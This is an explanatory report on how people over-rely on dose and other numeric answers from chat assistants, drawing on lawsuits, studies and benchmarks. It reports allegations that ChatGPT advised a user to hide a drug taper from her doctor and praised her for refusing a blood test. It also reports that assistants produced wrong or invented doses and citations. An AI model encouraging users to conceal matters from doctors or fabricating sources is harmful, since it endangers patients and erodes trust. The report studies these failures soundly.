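# Overreliance on Fluent Numeric Answers from Conversational Assistants

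## What overreliance on a number means and how it is measured

A conversational assistant is a chat program, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that answers questions in ordinary sentences. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. People ask these programs how much of a medicine to take, what a loan will cost in total or how much paint a room needs, and the reply usually contains a figure. Overreliance on a numeric answer means acting on a wrong figure when a feasible check would have shown the error. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, described much the same failure among pilots and clinicians long before chatbots existed, and most of the terms come from their work.

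In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI over a dosing schedule from ChatGPT. Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had severe epilepsy and took 400 mg a day of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug. She had learned that Amazon was cutting her job, she needed a new one by mid-February to stay in the United States, and she worried that the drug was affecting her speech. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about going down to 300 mg for her interviews. ChatGPT told her this was reasonable and quite feasible in her situation, and it produced schedules with lower doses as she asked more questions, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊前华人女工程师疑按照ChatGPT指示，自行减少抗癫痫药物后猝死* (2026), a Chinese-language account drawing on New York Times reporting.

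EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports the parents' allegation that GPT-4o, a model then available in ChatGPT, gave their daughter, Wan, a plan that began on January 16 and reduced her dose to zero over about 25 days. They also allege that ChatGPT advised her before a doctor's appointment on January 29 not to mention the taper, and afterwards praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured her lamotrigine level. Wan died on or about February 12. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. According to the complaint, her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, against a laboratory range of 3 to 14. The court has not ruled on whether the taper contributed to her death. OpenAI's spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said Wan had used an older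 version of ChatGPT that is no longer available.

The error in the 25-day figure is hard to pinpoint. The US drug label for lamotrigine calls for a reduction in stages over at least two weeks, by about half each week, so someone who had looked it up would have found little to object to in the length of the original plan. (The suit also alleges that ChatGPT later sped the reductions up, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026).) But Wan's neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, told the New York Times that with her history, he would not have considered any reduction at all. A check with a doctor who knew that history could have exposed the problem, and Wan could have made one at an appointment about two weeks into the taper.

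Only rough estimates exist of how many people could make such a mistake. About a third of US adults (32%) had turned to an AI chatbot for health information in the previous year, according to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), and most of them wanted quick and immediate advice. The largest recent increases are among people aged 45 and older and first-time users, according to NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*. These polls count people who ask for health information, but they don't measure how many act on a number they receive. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reported for the Pew Research Center that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. That doesn't measure reliance on a wrong number either, because a person can find a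 wrong dose helpful until it causes harm.

### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

Reliance means acting on a system's output, which can differ from trusting it. People may take a dose a chatbot gives them despite telling a pollster that they distrust chatbots, or look it up first despite saying that they trust them. Whether reliance is appropriate depends on whether the answer is correct as well as whether the person acts on it, which gives four cases.

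| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance, if a feasible check would have shown the error |
| **The person rejects it** | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The obvious thing to measure is how often people go along with the assistant. That rate says very little about overreliance, and a small calculation shows why. Let *p* be the share of the assistant's answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that a person accepts, and *b* the share of wrong answers that the person accepts. Then

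agreement = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Overreliance is measured by *b*, the share of wrong answers that a user accepts. The agreement rate and *p*, the share of the assistant's answers that are right, are not enough to calculate *b*, because the share of right answers the user accepts is also unknown. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 90 are right. One user accepts all 90 right answers and rejects all 10 wrong ones. Another accepts 81 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones, or 90% of each, so whether an answer is correct makes no difference to what this user does. Both agree with the assistant 90 times out of 100, but the second user has acted on nine wrong answers and rejected nine right ones.

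The problem gets worse as assistants improve. If an assistant gets 99 of 100 answers right, a user who accepts only the right ones agrees with it 99% of the time, while a user who accepts every answer agrees 100% of the time. To measure overreliance, an experimenter therefore has to know which answers were wrong, usually by planting the errors, and count how often users accept only those answers.

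The table leaves out whether a check was feasible and what a person does after rejecting an answer. A traveller who accepts a wrong conversion with no scales and no phone signal is unlucky, and it would be odd to group them under overreliance with someone who had the right figure printed on the box. Researchers have to decide what a person could reasonably have looked up, and they will reasonably disagree. The table also counts a person who rejects a wrong dose of 500 mg and takes 900 mg on a hunch as "appropriate", though nobody would call the outcome a success.

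### Automation bias and complacency

Mosier and Skitka, psychologists who studied pilots and other users of automated aids in the 1990s, gave the name "automation bias" to relying on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong automated advice, as when an assistant gives a dose of 50 ml instead of 5 ml and the person measures out 50. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not point it out, as when someone asks an assistant for a painkiller dose, gets a figure with no warning, and concludes that another medicine they have at home is safe to take with it.

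Omission errors are easy to overlook with conversational assistants because the figure itself may be correct. The user's mistake is to take the absence of a warning as a sign that there is no problem. A working smoke detector's silence is good evidence that there is no smoke, but a chat program that answers a question about a dose may not have considered the person's other medicines, and the reply often doesn't show whether it did.

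Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked. It overlaps with automation bias, and *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) traced both to how people divide their attention. The two are still worth distinguishing, because a person can monitor a system closely and still rely on the wrong source. Wan appears to have done so, according to press accounts. WPXI, citing the New York Times, reported that her chat logs contain at least 158 occasions on which she raised concerns about the taper. She took those concerns to the same program that had produced the schedule, which sometimes told her to talk to doctors but more often did not. Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reported that by 2025 she was averaging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT and had told it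 that she saw it "as a friend". A measure to keep her alert would have added little, but an independent source might have helped.

### Weight of advice

The table treats acceptance as all or nothing. With numbers people often do something in between: they had a figure in mind, they see another, and they move part of the way. Psychologists who study advice measure the movement with a quantity called the weight of advice:

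weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person first guesses that a dose should be 200 mg, then sees advice of 500 mg, and settles on 440 mg. The estimate moved 240 mg toward advice that was 300 mg away, so the weight of advice is 240 ÷ 300 = 0.8. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means that they split the difference, and 1 means that they adopted the advice fully. A final estimate of 560 mg would give 1.2, and one of 170 mg would give −0.1. Researchers commonly trim such values to 1 or 0. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and researchers exclude the case.

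The formula for weight of advice does not include the correct answer, so the example gives 0.8 whether the advice helped or hurt. If the right dose was 480 mg, moving to 440 cut the person's error from 280 mg to 40. If the right dose was 220 mg, the same move raised the error from 20 mg to 220. A high value is therefore evidence of reliance, but it is evidence of overreliance only if the experimenter knows that the advice was bad. Averages are also ambiguous, since a mean of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone split the difference or one in which half ignored the advice and half adopted it completely.

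*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) is the best-known study to apply the measure to numbers from machines. In one experiment, about 200 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph. All then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was within a pound of the truth. Half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. The researchers found the same preference when people forecast the chart positions of songs and predicted how attractive one person would find another.

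This finding is about how advice is labelled, and because the advice in the weight experiment was good, people who relied on it more were better off. Logg, Minson and Moore also found that the preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. In *Who Is the Expert?*, Hou and Jung (2021) changed only how they described the human and the algorithm, and got people to favour the algorithm in one experiment and the human in another. The adviser's perceived competence accounted for the difference. The extra weight people give a number because a machine produced it does not seem to be fixed.

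Applying these results to conversational assistants requires a further inference. The participants saw only a labeled figure, whereas an assistant's figure comes with explanations and recommendations. The participants also had to commit to an estimate first. Many people who ask an assistant for a dose or a tax rate do so because they have no estimate, so the formula lacks its first input and they can only accept or reject the number.

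### What sets numbers apart

A reader can notice a garbled sentence, and perhaps a diagnosis that fits none of the symptoms, but a wrong number looks like a right one. *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) tested versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini that have since been replaced. It asked each assistant for the maximum safe dose of a local anaesthetic for ten described patients. For one patient, ChatGPT and Copilot both gave the correct answer, 165 mg. For another, who was to receive a mixture of drugs, both gave 270 mg when the correct answer was 40 mg.

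ChatGPT and Copilot gave identical figures for four of the ten patients, but only one of those four figures was correct. A user who put the same question to both assistants might have been reassured by matching answers that were wrong.

The errors also varied widely in size. ChatGPT's figure was above the safe maximum for nine patients out of ten. The smallest excess was 21 ml against a limit of 18 ml, or 17% too much, which might or might not do harm. The largest was the 270 mg dose, nearly seven times the limit. Copilot also erred in the other direction, with 33.75 mg for a patient who could have had 123.75 mg. Gemini gave only three ranges and no specific doses, and told the user to consult a professional. A simple count of wrong answers does not distinguish a rounding difference from a fatal dose. Experiments are needed to measure how often people notice errors of different sizes. Neither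 the look of the figure nor the tone of the sentence around it gives them much indication of an error.

Finally, a person can act on a number at once, whereas general advice about a drug needs some interpretation first, which gives the person a chance to stop and think or ask someone. Another lawsuit against OpenAI concerns Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose in 2025 at age 19. His parents allege that ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug, with the herbal supplement kratom, CBS News reported. After he wrote that kratom was making him nauseous, ChatGPT allegedly suggested, unprompted, that 0.25 to 0.5 mg of Xanax would be one of the "best moves right now", according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. Taken alone, that is an ordinary starting dose for an adult with anxiety; the danger the parents describe lay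 in combining it with kratom. Xanax comes in tablets of 0.25 and 0.5 mg, so he could have followed the suggestion without converting or measuring anything.

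## How a conversational assistant arrives at a number, and where errors enter

Many wrong numbers from assistants, like the Xanax figure in the Nelson case, would be right for a different patient, product or tax year, and the arithmetic behind them may be correct.

Suppose a parent asks how much liquid paracetamol to give a child who weighs 20 kg. (The figures here illustrate an error and are not dosing advice.) The reply uses a dose of 15 mg per kilogram of body weight and a liquid with 120 mg of the drug in every 5 mL:

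20 kg × 15 mg/kg = 300 mg

300 mg ÷ 120 mg × 5 mL = 12.5 mL

Both lines are correct. But paracetamol liquid also comes in a strength of 250 mg per 5 mL, and if that is the bottle on the parent's shelf, the same 12.5 mL delivers more than twice the intended dose:

12.5 mL ÷ 5 mL × 250 mg = 625 mg

The right volume of the stronger liquid would have been 6 mL. The parent didn't mention the strength and the assistant didn't ask, so the assistant assumed one. Checking the arithmetic on a calculator would have confirmed the 12.5, so only the strength printed on the bottle's label could have revealed the error.

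### From the question to the figure

Answering a numeric question can require an assistant to read it, fill in missing details, choose a reference value and a formula, convert units, calculate, round, and word the result. A language model may write out all these steps or give only the final figure. In either case, a mistake at an early step carries through to the end.

An assistant can overlook even facts stated in the question. *RxEval* (2026), a test of how well 16 language models recommend medicines, describes two recurring failures in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ignore something in the patient's record, such as an allergy or a current medicine, or they fail to draw a conclusion that the record supports, for instance that the laboratory values point to impaired kidneys and the prescription needs adjusting. Kidneys clear many drugs from the body, so a normal dose can build up in someone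 whose kidneys work poorly. In *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation*, respiratory physicians reviewed 45 wrong recommendations for hospital patients with pneumonia. They judged 43 safe but suboptimal and two potentially unsafe. Both of the potentially unsafe recommendations took too little account of liver or kidney function.

Errors can also enter when a question omits a fact the answer depends on, because the assistant can ask for it, guess, or answer as if it didn't matter. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) introduced DoseBench, a set of 230 questions about adult doses of ibuprofen and acetaminophen (paracetamol). The questions describe doses already taken and when, and some leave out a fact that the label's rules require. Eight models had similar overall accuracy, but they differed widely in how often they wrongly approved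 a dose and how often they identified that information was missing. Two assistants with the same accuracy can therefore carry quite different risks, since wrongly telling someone to take another dose is usually a worse mistake than wrongly telling them to wait.

The reference value is the 15 mg per kilogram in the paracetamol example, or the tax-free allowance in a question about pay. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) shows how easily such a value can be attached to the wrong context. The researchers used software to extract doses from US drug labels for a dataset. The software found text that had the form of a dose, but some maintenance doses were filed as maximum doses and some adult doses as children's. The researchers then had to check whether each candidate was a dose of the drug in question, whether it was the complete dose, what kind of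 dose it was, and who it was for. These errors arose in building a dataset, not in a chatbot's replies, but the finished dataset also shows why a misplaced dose is hard to spot. Its 1,848 entries contain only 449 distinct values, and the same amounts recur across many drugs, so a figure that belongs to another drug or age group looks normal.

A model may also use a different version of a formula from the one the questioner needs. For example, CKD-EPI, an equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test, has a 2009 version and a 2021 version. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) reports that this was a common failure in its tests on medical calculations. A simpler example is finding the tax in a price of £120 that includes 20% sales tax. The tax is £20, because £100 plus 20% makes £120. Taking 20% of £120 uses the wrong formula and gives £24, even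 though the arithmetic is correct.

Units, rounding and wording come last, but they can still introduce errors into a correct result. Rounding 12.5 mL to 13 mL adds 4%, but rounding 0.25 mg to 0.3 mg adds 20%. "300 mg four times a day" is four times as much as "300 mg a day in four doses", but a tired reader could easily confuse them.

### Digits as text and digits from a tool

A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one, usually with some randomness. Unless the model uses a tool, it produces the digits of a dose the same way it produces the words around them.

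The method can produce correct doses because training text often puts a drug's name near its usual dose. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* compared the probabilities that two small models gave to the true dose and to a false alternative, before any attempt to teach them the false one. The true dose was ahead by an average of 2.04 nats (a logarithmic unit) in one model and 3.35 in the other, corresponding to it being about 8 and 28 times as probable as the false one. The models had learned a good deal about doses, but they still gave the false dose some probability, so it could sometimes appear in an answer.

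Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "500 mg" a probability of 0.6, "250 mg" 0.3 and "1,000 mg" 0.1. If someone asks three times in fresh chats, the chance that all three answers agree is

0.6³ + 0.3³ + 0.1³ ≈ 0.24

Someone who asks once sees a single figure and none of this spread, though most attempts to estimate how confident a model is in a number use it.

Errors are more likely in arithmetic than in familiar doses, since the exact calculation may never have appeared in the training text. Krohn-Grimberghe found that answers for powers and logarithms of decimal numbers were often slightly wrong. Many assistants can avoid this by writing the expression, having a calculator or short computer program evaluate it, and putting the result in their answer. The software gives the same result every time for the same input, so this removes errors in multiplication, powers and logarithms,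 as well as unit errors if the program handles units.

The tool does not correct errors in its input. In the paracetamol example, it would receive 120 mg per 5 mL and return 12.5 mL. It also does not correct a wrong formula, a value from the wrong patient, or a misleading sentence around the result.

Users often cannot tell whether a number came from a tool, and researchers sometimes can't either. Krohn-Grimberghe tested two models from Zhipu AI, GLM-4.6V and its successor GLM-4.7. Both could run Python code, though the prompts did not tell them to. The older model answered 52% of the basic test correctly, compared with 36% for the newer one. Krohn-Grimberghe suspected that the older model had used Python for some of the sums, but did not investigate.

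Ordinary software can also introduce errors. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) tested a phone program in which a small language model reads a prescription and a fixed rule then links the numbers to text up to 50 characters away. Across three versions of the program, the rule introduced 7 of the 8 dosing errors on drugs that the program had named correctly. It changed atorvastatin from once to twice a day because the 50 characters reached the line for metformin, and it cut cetirizine from five days to three because they reached the line for azithromycin. These were small models on a cheap phone, so their error counts are weak evidence about the leading assistants, but the case is a reason not to assume that the rule-based part of a system is the safe part.

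### Antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys

In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) tested assistants on questions that require nearly all of these steps. Between July and September 2025, six investigators entered the same three cases, word for word, into ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity and OpenEvidence, an assistant for clinicians that draws on medical literature. They used the free versions, except that two investigators had access to Copilot through their institutions.

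The first case was a 25-year-old woman of 60 kg with severe acute kidney injury who had passed no urine for 24 hours. The prompt gave her blood results and asked for a regimen of the antibiotic cefepime that would keep enough of the drug in her blood at all times to stop a named bacterium. The second case also involved cefepime, for an 11-year-old boy on a machine that filters the blood continuously. The third involved the antibiotic meropenem, for a 10 kg toddler on the same kind of machine at a high flow rate. After each reply, the investigators asked how the assistant had reached its conclusion. The assistant sometimes changed its recommended dose in response, but the investigators counted only the first dose.

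The team had agreed beforehand on reference answers drawn from the research literature. An answer got full credit if it matched the dose, the interval and the infusion time, and partial credit if only the daily total matched. The investigators also compared the answers with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use. Separately, each investigator asked one assistant every question three times in new browser sessions.

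| Assistant | Agreement with the literature | Agreement with Lexicomp | Identical pairs among three runs (maximum 3) | Average variation in daily dose between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94% | 72% | 2.25 | 50% |
| Copilot | 69% | 69% | 1.5 | 126% |
| Claude | 69% | 28% | 0.25 | 108% |
| Perplexity | 69% | 64% | 1.5 | 263% |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 42% | 0.5 | 469% |
| Gemini | 28% | 6% | 0.75 | 248% |

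The last column gives the gap between the highest and lowest daily dose as a percentage of the lowest. ChatGPT's highest dose was on average almost six times its lowest (a 469% gap) for the same patient described in the same words. In the largest gap in the study, 1,000%, the highest dose was eleven times the lowest.

The agreement scores are less reliable than they look because they depend heavily on the reference. Claude's score drops from 69% to 28% when the reference changes from the team's reading of the literature to Lexicomp, so the two references must differ a good deal. The team also acknowledged that experts often give a range for such patients. The variation between runs doesn't depend on any reference, since two daily doses that differ elevenfold in answer to the same question cannot both be right for the patient. But with three cases and one investigator repeating the questions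 for each assistant, the study is too small to rank the assistants by consistency.

Hambrick and colleagues attribute the variation to text prediction with random sampling, which is surely part of the cause. But they recorded only the replies, so they could not say how much came from different reference values, different formulas or arithmetic errors. Showing the working was not associated with better answers. ChatGPT used equations about how the body clears a drug in 15 of 18 replies and agreed with the literature half the time, while OpenEvidence used none and agreed most often.

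One reply from Claude shows how an error can enter after a correct calculation. For the toddler, Claude correctly converted the machine's flow rate to the child's size. It then recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day, at most half of what the literature supports, and described this as 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour. The correct conversion is 1.3 to 1.7 mg per kilogram per hour. The figures 13 and 17 are the hourly amounts for the whole child (320 ÷ 24 is about 13), mislabeled as per-kilogram rates. A nurse who set the pump by the daily total would have given too little, and one who set it by the hourly rate would have given over 3,000 mg a day, roughly three times the amount the literature supports, or more.

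Gemini and Claude also gave invented citations. The reported shares were a third of Gemini's sources and about a sixth of Claude's, but these represent only one of three Gemini replies whose sources could be checked and one of six from Claude. Any sources the other four assistants cited were real, although ChatGPT once attached one to the wrong claim.

### When the sources are real and the dose is wrong

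OpenEvidence did best in the kidney cases. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations it returned to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the references supported the claims, but a University of Wisconsin–Madison study did and found problems.

Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy asked OpenEvidence questions about drug treatment. According to the school's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), the replies included a dangerously high dose of a heart medication. On a question about managing miscarriage, OpenEvidence summarised research that did not apply. Medical librarians write in *Article of Interest* (2026) that earlier research had largely overlooked such errors in summarising sources. Findings from selected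 questions can show that a kind of error happens but not how often. They still matter because, by the company's own count, almost two-thirds of US physicians use the tool.

Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes an earlier model that recommended a starting energy of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the chest in one direction. The source it cited discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current both ways and use less energy. The link led to a genuine article on defibrillators, so a user would have had to read it with some care to see that it didn't support the figure.

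### Medical calculation benchmarks

Three kidney cases are too few to give an error rate, so researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The best known for medical calculations is MedCalc-Bench, from 2024. *Medmarks* (2026) describes it as having 1,100 questions, 20 for each of 55 medical calculators. Each question gives a patient note and asks for one value. Some calculators add up points for risk factors, and the answer must match the reference exactly. Others apply an equation, and the answer must be within 5% of the reference.

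The early scores were poor. GPT-4 scored 51% when given one worked example. On a later version with corrected labels, the best models on a public leaderboard, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 35% without tools. Readers who took these scores as a measure of how often an assistant would get a patient's calculation wrong had reason to be alarmed.

Krohn-Grimberghe argues that the test mostly measured memory of the formulas. Doctors don't memorise them; they open a calculator and type in the values. So Krohn-Grimberghe pasted each calculator's formula and scoring rules into the prompt and changed nothing else.

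| Model | Formula in the prompt | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | No | 1,100 | 51.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | Yes | 1,100 | 81.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | No | 275 | 36.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | Yes | 275 | 85.5% |

Adding instructions to work step by step raised GLM-4.6V's score only to 82%, which left 198 wrong answers. Krohn-Grimberghe gave those 198 questions to GPT-5.2-Thinking, a much stronger model from OpenAI, with search and tools switched on. It solved 140. Of the 58 it missed, 19 were due to faults in the benchmark, 10 were too ambiguous to judge, and 29 were probably errors by the model. Adding the 140 to GLM-4.6V's 902 correct answers gives 94.7% of the 1,100, and crediting the faulty and ambiguous questions as well gives 97.4%.

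This range is an estimate of what GPT-5.2 could score, not a score it achieved. It assumes that GPT-5.2 would also have solved the 902 questions it never attempted, and the audit relied partly on GPT-5.2's own assessment of its misses. Even so, the older scores are out of date. With perhaps 3 to 5% left to gain, and newer models such as GPT-5.4 already out, MedCalc-Bench can do little to separate the leading models when they have the formula and a tool.

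Krohn-Grimberghe also estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Failing to recall the formula accounted for about 30 percentage points, arithmetic errors for 5 to 13, and taking wrong values from the patient's note for 3 to 5. A formula sheet and a code tool prevent most errors of the first two kinds. The remaining errors are like the one in the paracetamol example, where a correct procedure is applied to a wrong value.

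Krohn-Grimberghe also found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's own calculators, which meant the answer key needed correcting. One risk score gave patients no points for liver disease because "disease" was misspelled. Another calculator, which converts opioids to an equivalent amount of morphine, used a factor of 0.13 for fentanyl patches, while the current US guideline uses 2.4, about 18 times as much. Such an error repeats identically for every patient, so asking twice won't reveal it. For this reason, later work has switched to the corrected version, including *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026).

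A MedCalc-Bench question tells the model which value to compute, but most people who want a number don't name a formula. *MedCalc-Pro* (2026), a harder successor with 2,268 questions, is closer to real use. Some of its questions state only a goal and leave the model to choose the calculator, some need several calculators, and some use one calculator's result as input to another. Success therefore depends more on the early steps, such as choosing the calculator.

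We can only infer how far this applies to taxes or household sums. Calculating take-home pay requires no logarithms, mostly just subtraction and percentages. But allowances and rates change from year to year and depend on where a person lives and what else they earn. Reference values and missing facts therefore probably cause a larger share of the errors than in MedCalc-Bench, and arithmetic a smaller share.

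### Why rarer errors can still matter

In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, Chase, Most and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2023 write drug regimens for seven intensive care patients. Seven specialist pharmacists reviewed each regimen. They found a potentially life-threatening recommendation in 16% of their reviews of GPT-4's regimens and 57% of their reviews of Claude-2's. For a patient with raised pressure in the skull, one model recommended 250 mL of a very concentrated salt solution that clinicians typically give in 30 mL doses.

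Benchmark results show a clear downward trend in errors, although no study has put the same questions to the models of 2023 and those of late 2026. Claims that dosing errors remain common also need some care. In October 2026, while promoting its new dose verification tool, the clinical AI company Doximity said that general-purpose models made many dose errors and that the tool did better in the company's own testing (Hughes, 2026, *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*).

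Assistants can give out as many wrong numbers as before even as their error rate falls, because use grows too. An assistant that gets 20% of 1,000 questions wrong gives out 200 wrong figures, and so does a better one that gets 2% of 10,000 questions wrong. Even at the lower rate, someone who asks 50 numerical questions a year has a 64% chance of receiving at least one wrong answer that year (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), assuming the errors are independent.

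Benchmark scores also don't reflect the size of an error. On MedCalc-Bench, an equation result that is 6% too high loses the same point as one that is ten times too high. Hospitals routinely give potassium to patients with low levels, but even small dosing errors can cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances, according to *Don’t stop the heart*. That study also criticises an earlier benchmark for testing potassium doses against a single rule, which leaves out much of what makes the real decision dangerous. An assistant could pass such a test and still recommend a lethal dose for a patient whom the rule doesn't fit.

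## Which features of an answer make its number believable

A person who asks an assistant for a dose or a total sees the finished reply, not the steps that produced it. Anyone who can't check the figure has to judge it by other things: how exact it is, how smoothly the text reads, how long and how confident it is, and whether reasoning or sources come with it. Such a cue helps only if right answers have it more often than wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the help:

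odds of being right, given the cue = odds before × (share of right answers with the cue ÷ share of wrong answers with the cue)

Suppose an assistant is right nine times out of ten, so the odds that an answer is right start at 9 to 1. If a feature appears in 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, seeing it doubles the odds to 18 to 1. A feature that appears in 95% of both leaves the odds at 9 to 1, even if readers find it reassuring.

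### Exact figures

"12.5 mL" and "about 10 to 15 mL" have the same midpoint but imply different precision. By scientific convention, a measured value is good to within half a unit of its last digit, so 12.5 stands for anything from 12.45 to 12.55, a margin of 0.4% either way. The range allows 20% either way. Scientists call the digits that convey this precision significant figures. 12.5 has three and 12.50 has four, but the final zeros in a whole number such as 300 may or may not count. Everyday speech is looser, and people treat multiples of 5 as round, so "65%" can pass for an approximation while "52%" sounds exact, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025).

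A calculated figure can't be more exact than the numbers that went into it. If a child weighs 20 kg to the nearest kilogram, a calculation that gives 12.5 mL supports any dose from 12.2 to 12.8 mL. Giving that range shows the uncertainty from rounding the weight, but it would not have helped the parent with the stronger bottle of paracetamol, who needed 6 mL.

An exact estimate can be worse than a rough one even when it is closer to the truth. *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence* (Welsh, Navarro and Begg, 2011) compares two guesses at the height of Everest, which it gives as 8,844.43 m. "8,925 metres" is closer than "9 km", but it implies accuracy to the metre and is off by about 80 m. The true height is well within the range of 8.5 to 9.5 km that "9 km" implies.

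In 2014 the psychologists Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer tested whether people take precise numbers as a sign of confidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments. In one, participants saw answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions, some to the hundredth of a mile (20.85 miles) and some to the mile (21 miles). They judged those who gave the more precise answers to be more confident. In the other, participants played a game like the television show *The Price Is Right*, in which audience members suggested prices such as $63 or $60. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* explains that participants had to choose which audience members would advise them in later rounds, and they preferred the ones who had given exact prices.

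Later work supports the effect but suggests it is modest. In a preregistered study of 195 people, *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (Loschelder, 2020) found that people followed advice more as it became more precise, though the relationship was not strong. Knowledge can also reverse the effect. *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* reports five negotiation experiments with 1,320 people. Amateurs were swayed more as opening prices became more precise, but experts were swayed only up to a point, beyond which they took the extra digits as a sign of incompetence. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* found the same reversal among 400 estate agents, even when the item for sale was a motor yacht. Someone who asks an assistant for a dose is usually an amateur too.

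The closest test with AI comes from marketing. In five studies, Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021) found that consumers rated an AI's information more highly, and were more willing to act on it, when its numbers were precise. The effect depended on how accurate the AI's information was. The studies measured intentions about products, so we can only guess how far the result applies to a dose.

In people, exactness is a weak sign of accuracy. Welsh, Navarro and Begg had 40 people study a list of facts and then recall 20 four-digit numbers from it. None of the numbers ended in zero, yet participants rounded about half of their answers. A person's more exact answers tended to be more accurate, with an average rank correlation of 0.22 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But the seven participants who gave every answer to the last digit were off by 23.3% on average, compared with 12.6% for the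 rest. They seem to have typed in digits whether or not they knew them.

A conversational assistant is more like those seven. It can give extra digits with no extra effort, and a calculator returns as many for a wrong input as for a right one. Copilot's figure in the local anaesthetic test, 33.75 mg, was given to the hundredth of a milligram but was far too low. Models may also avoid rounding when they have nothing to go on. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), models trained to follow instructions avoided round numbers when asked to pick any number, while the same kinds of models before that training did not. This is only weak evidence, because picking a number isn't the same as estimating one. Older models also had trouble with rounding itself. In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), some of the larger models asked to express 93786.33378597 to two significant figures favoured 93786.33, which has two decimal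 places, over the correct answer, 94000.

### Fluent wording and length

Fluency is a poor guide because it hardly varies. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that wrong answers from language models are often indistinguishable from right ones in tone and fluency. The ratio in the formula is therefore close to 1. A garbled reply would still be a reason for doubt, but current assistants rarely produce one.

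In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 122 people to estimate the probability that a model's answers were right. Each person judged 40 answers with the model's usual explanations, without seeing how confident the model was. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. All three models are now old. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities and compared it with the participants' estimates.

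Steyvers and colleagues first compared the participants' calibration with the models'. If people give answers a 90% chance of being right and only 60% of them are, the estimates are 30 points too high. The researchers sorted the estimates into bands and averaged the gaps between estimated and actual accuracy, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The participants' error was much larger than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

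They also measured discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, as how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' token probabilities scored 75%, 75% and 78%, while the participants' estimates scored 59%, 60% and 59%. Most of the information about errors in the token probabilities was missing from the text that people read.

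A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanation. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long versions, depending on the model, 24 to 34 for the short ones, and 9 for the shortest, which gave no reasons. Longer explanations made participants more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

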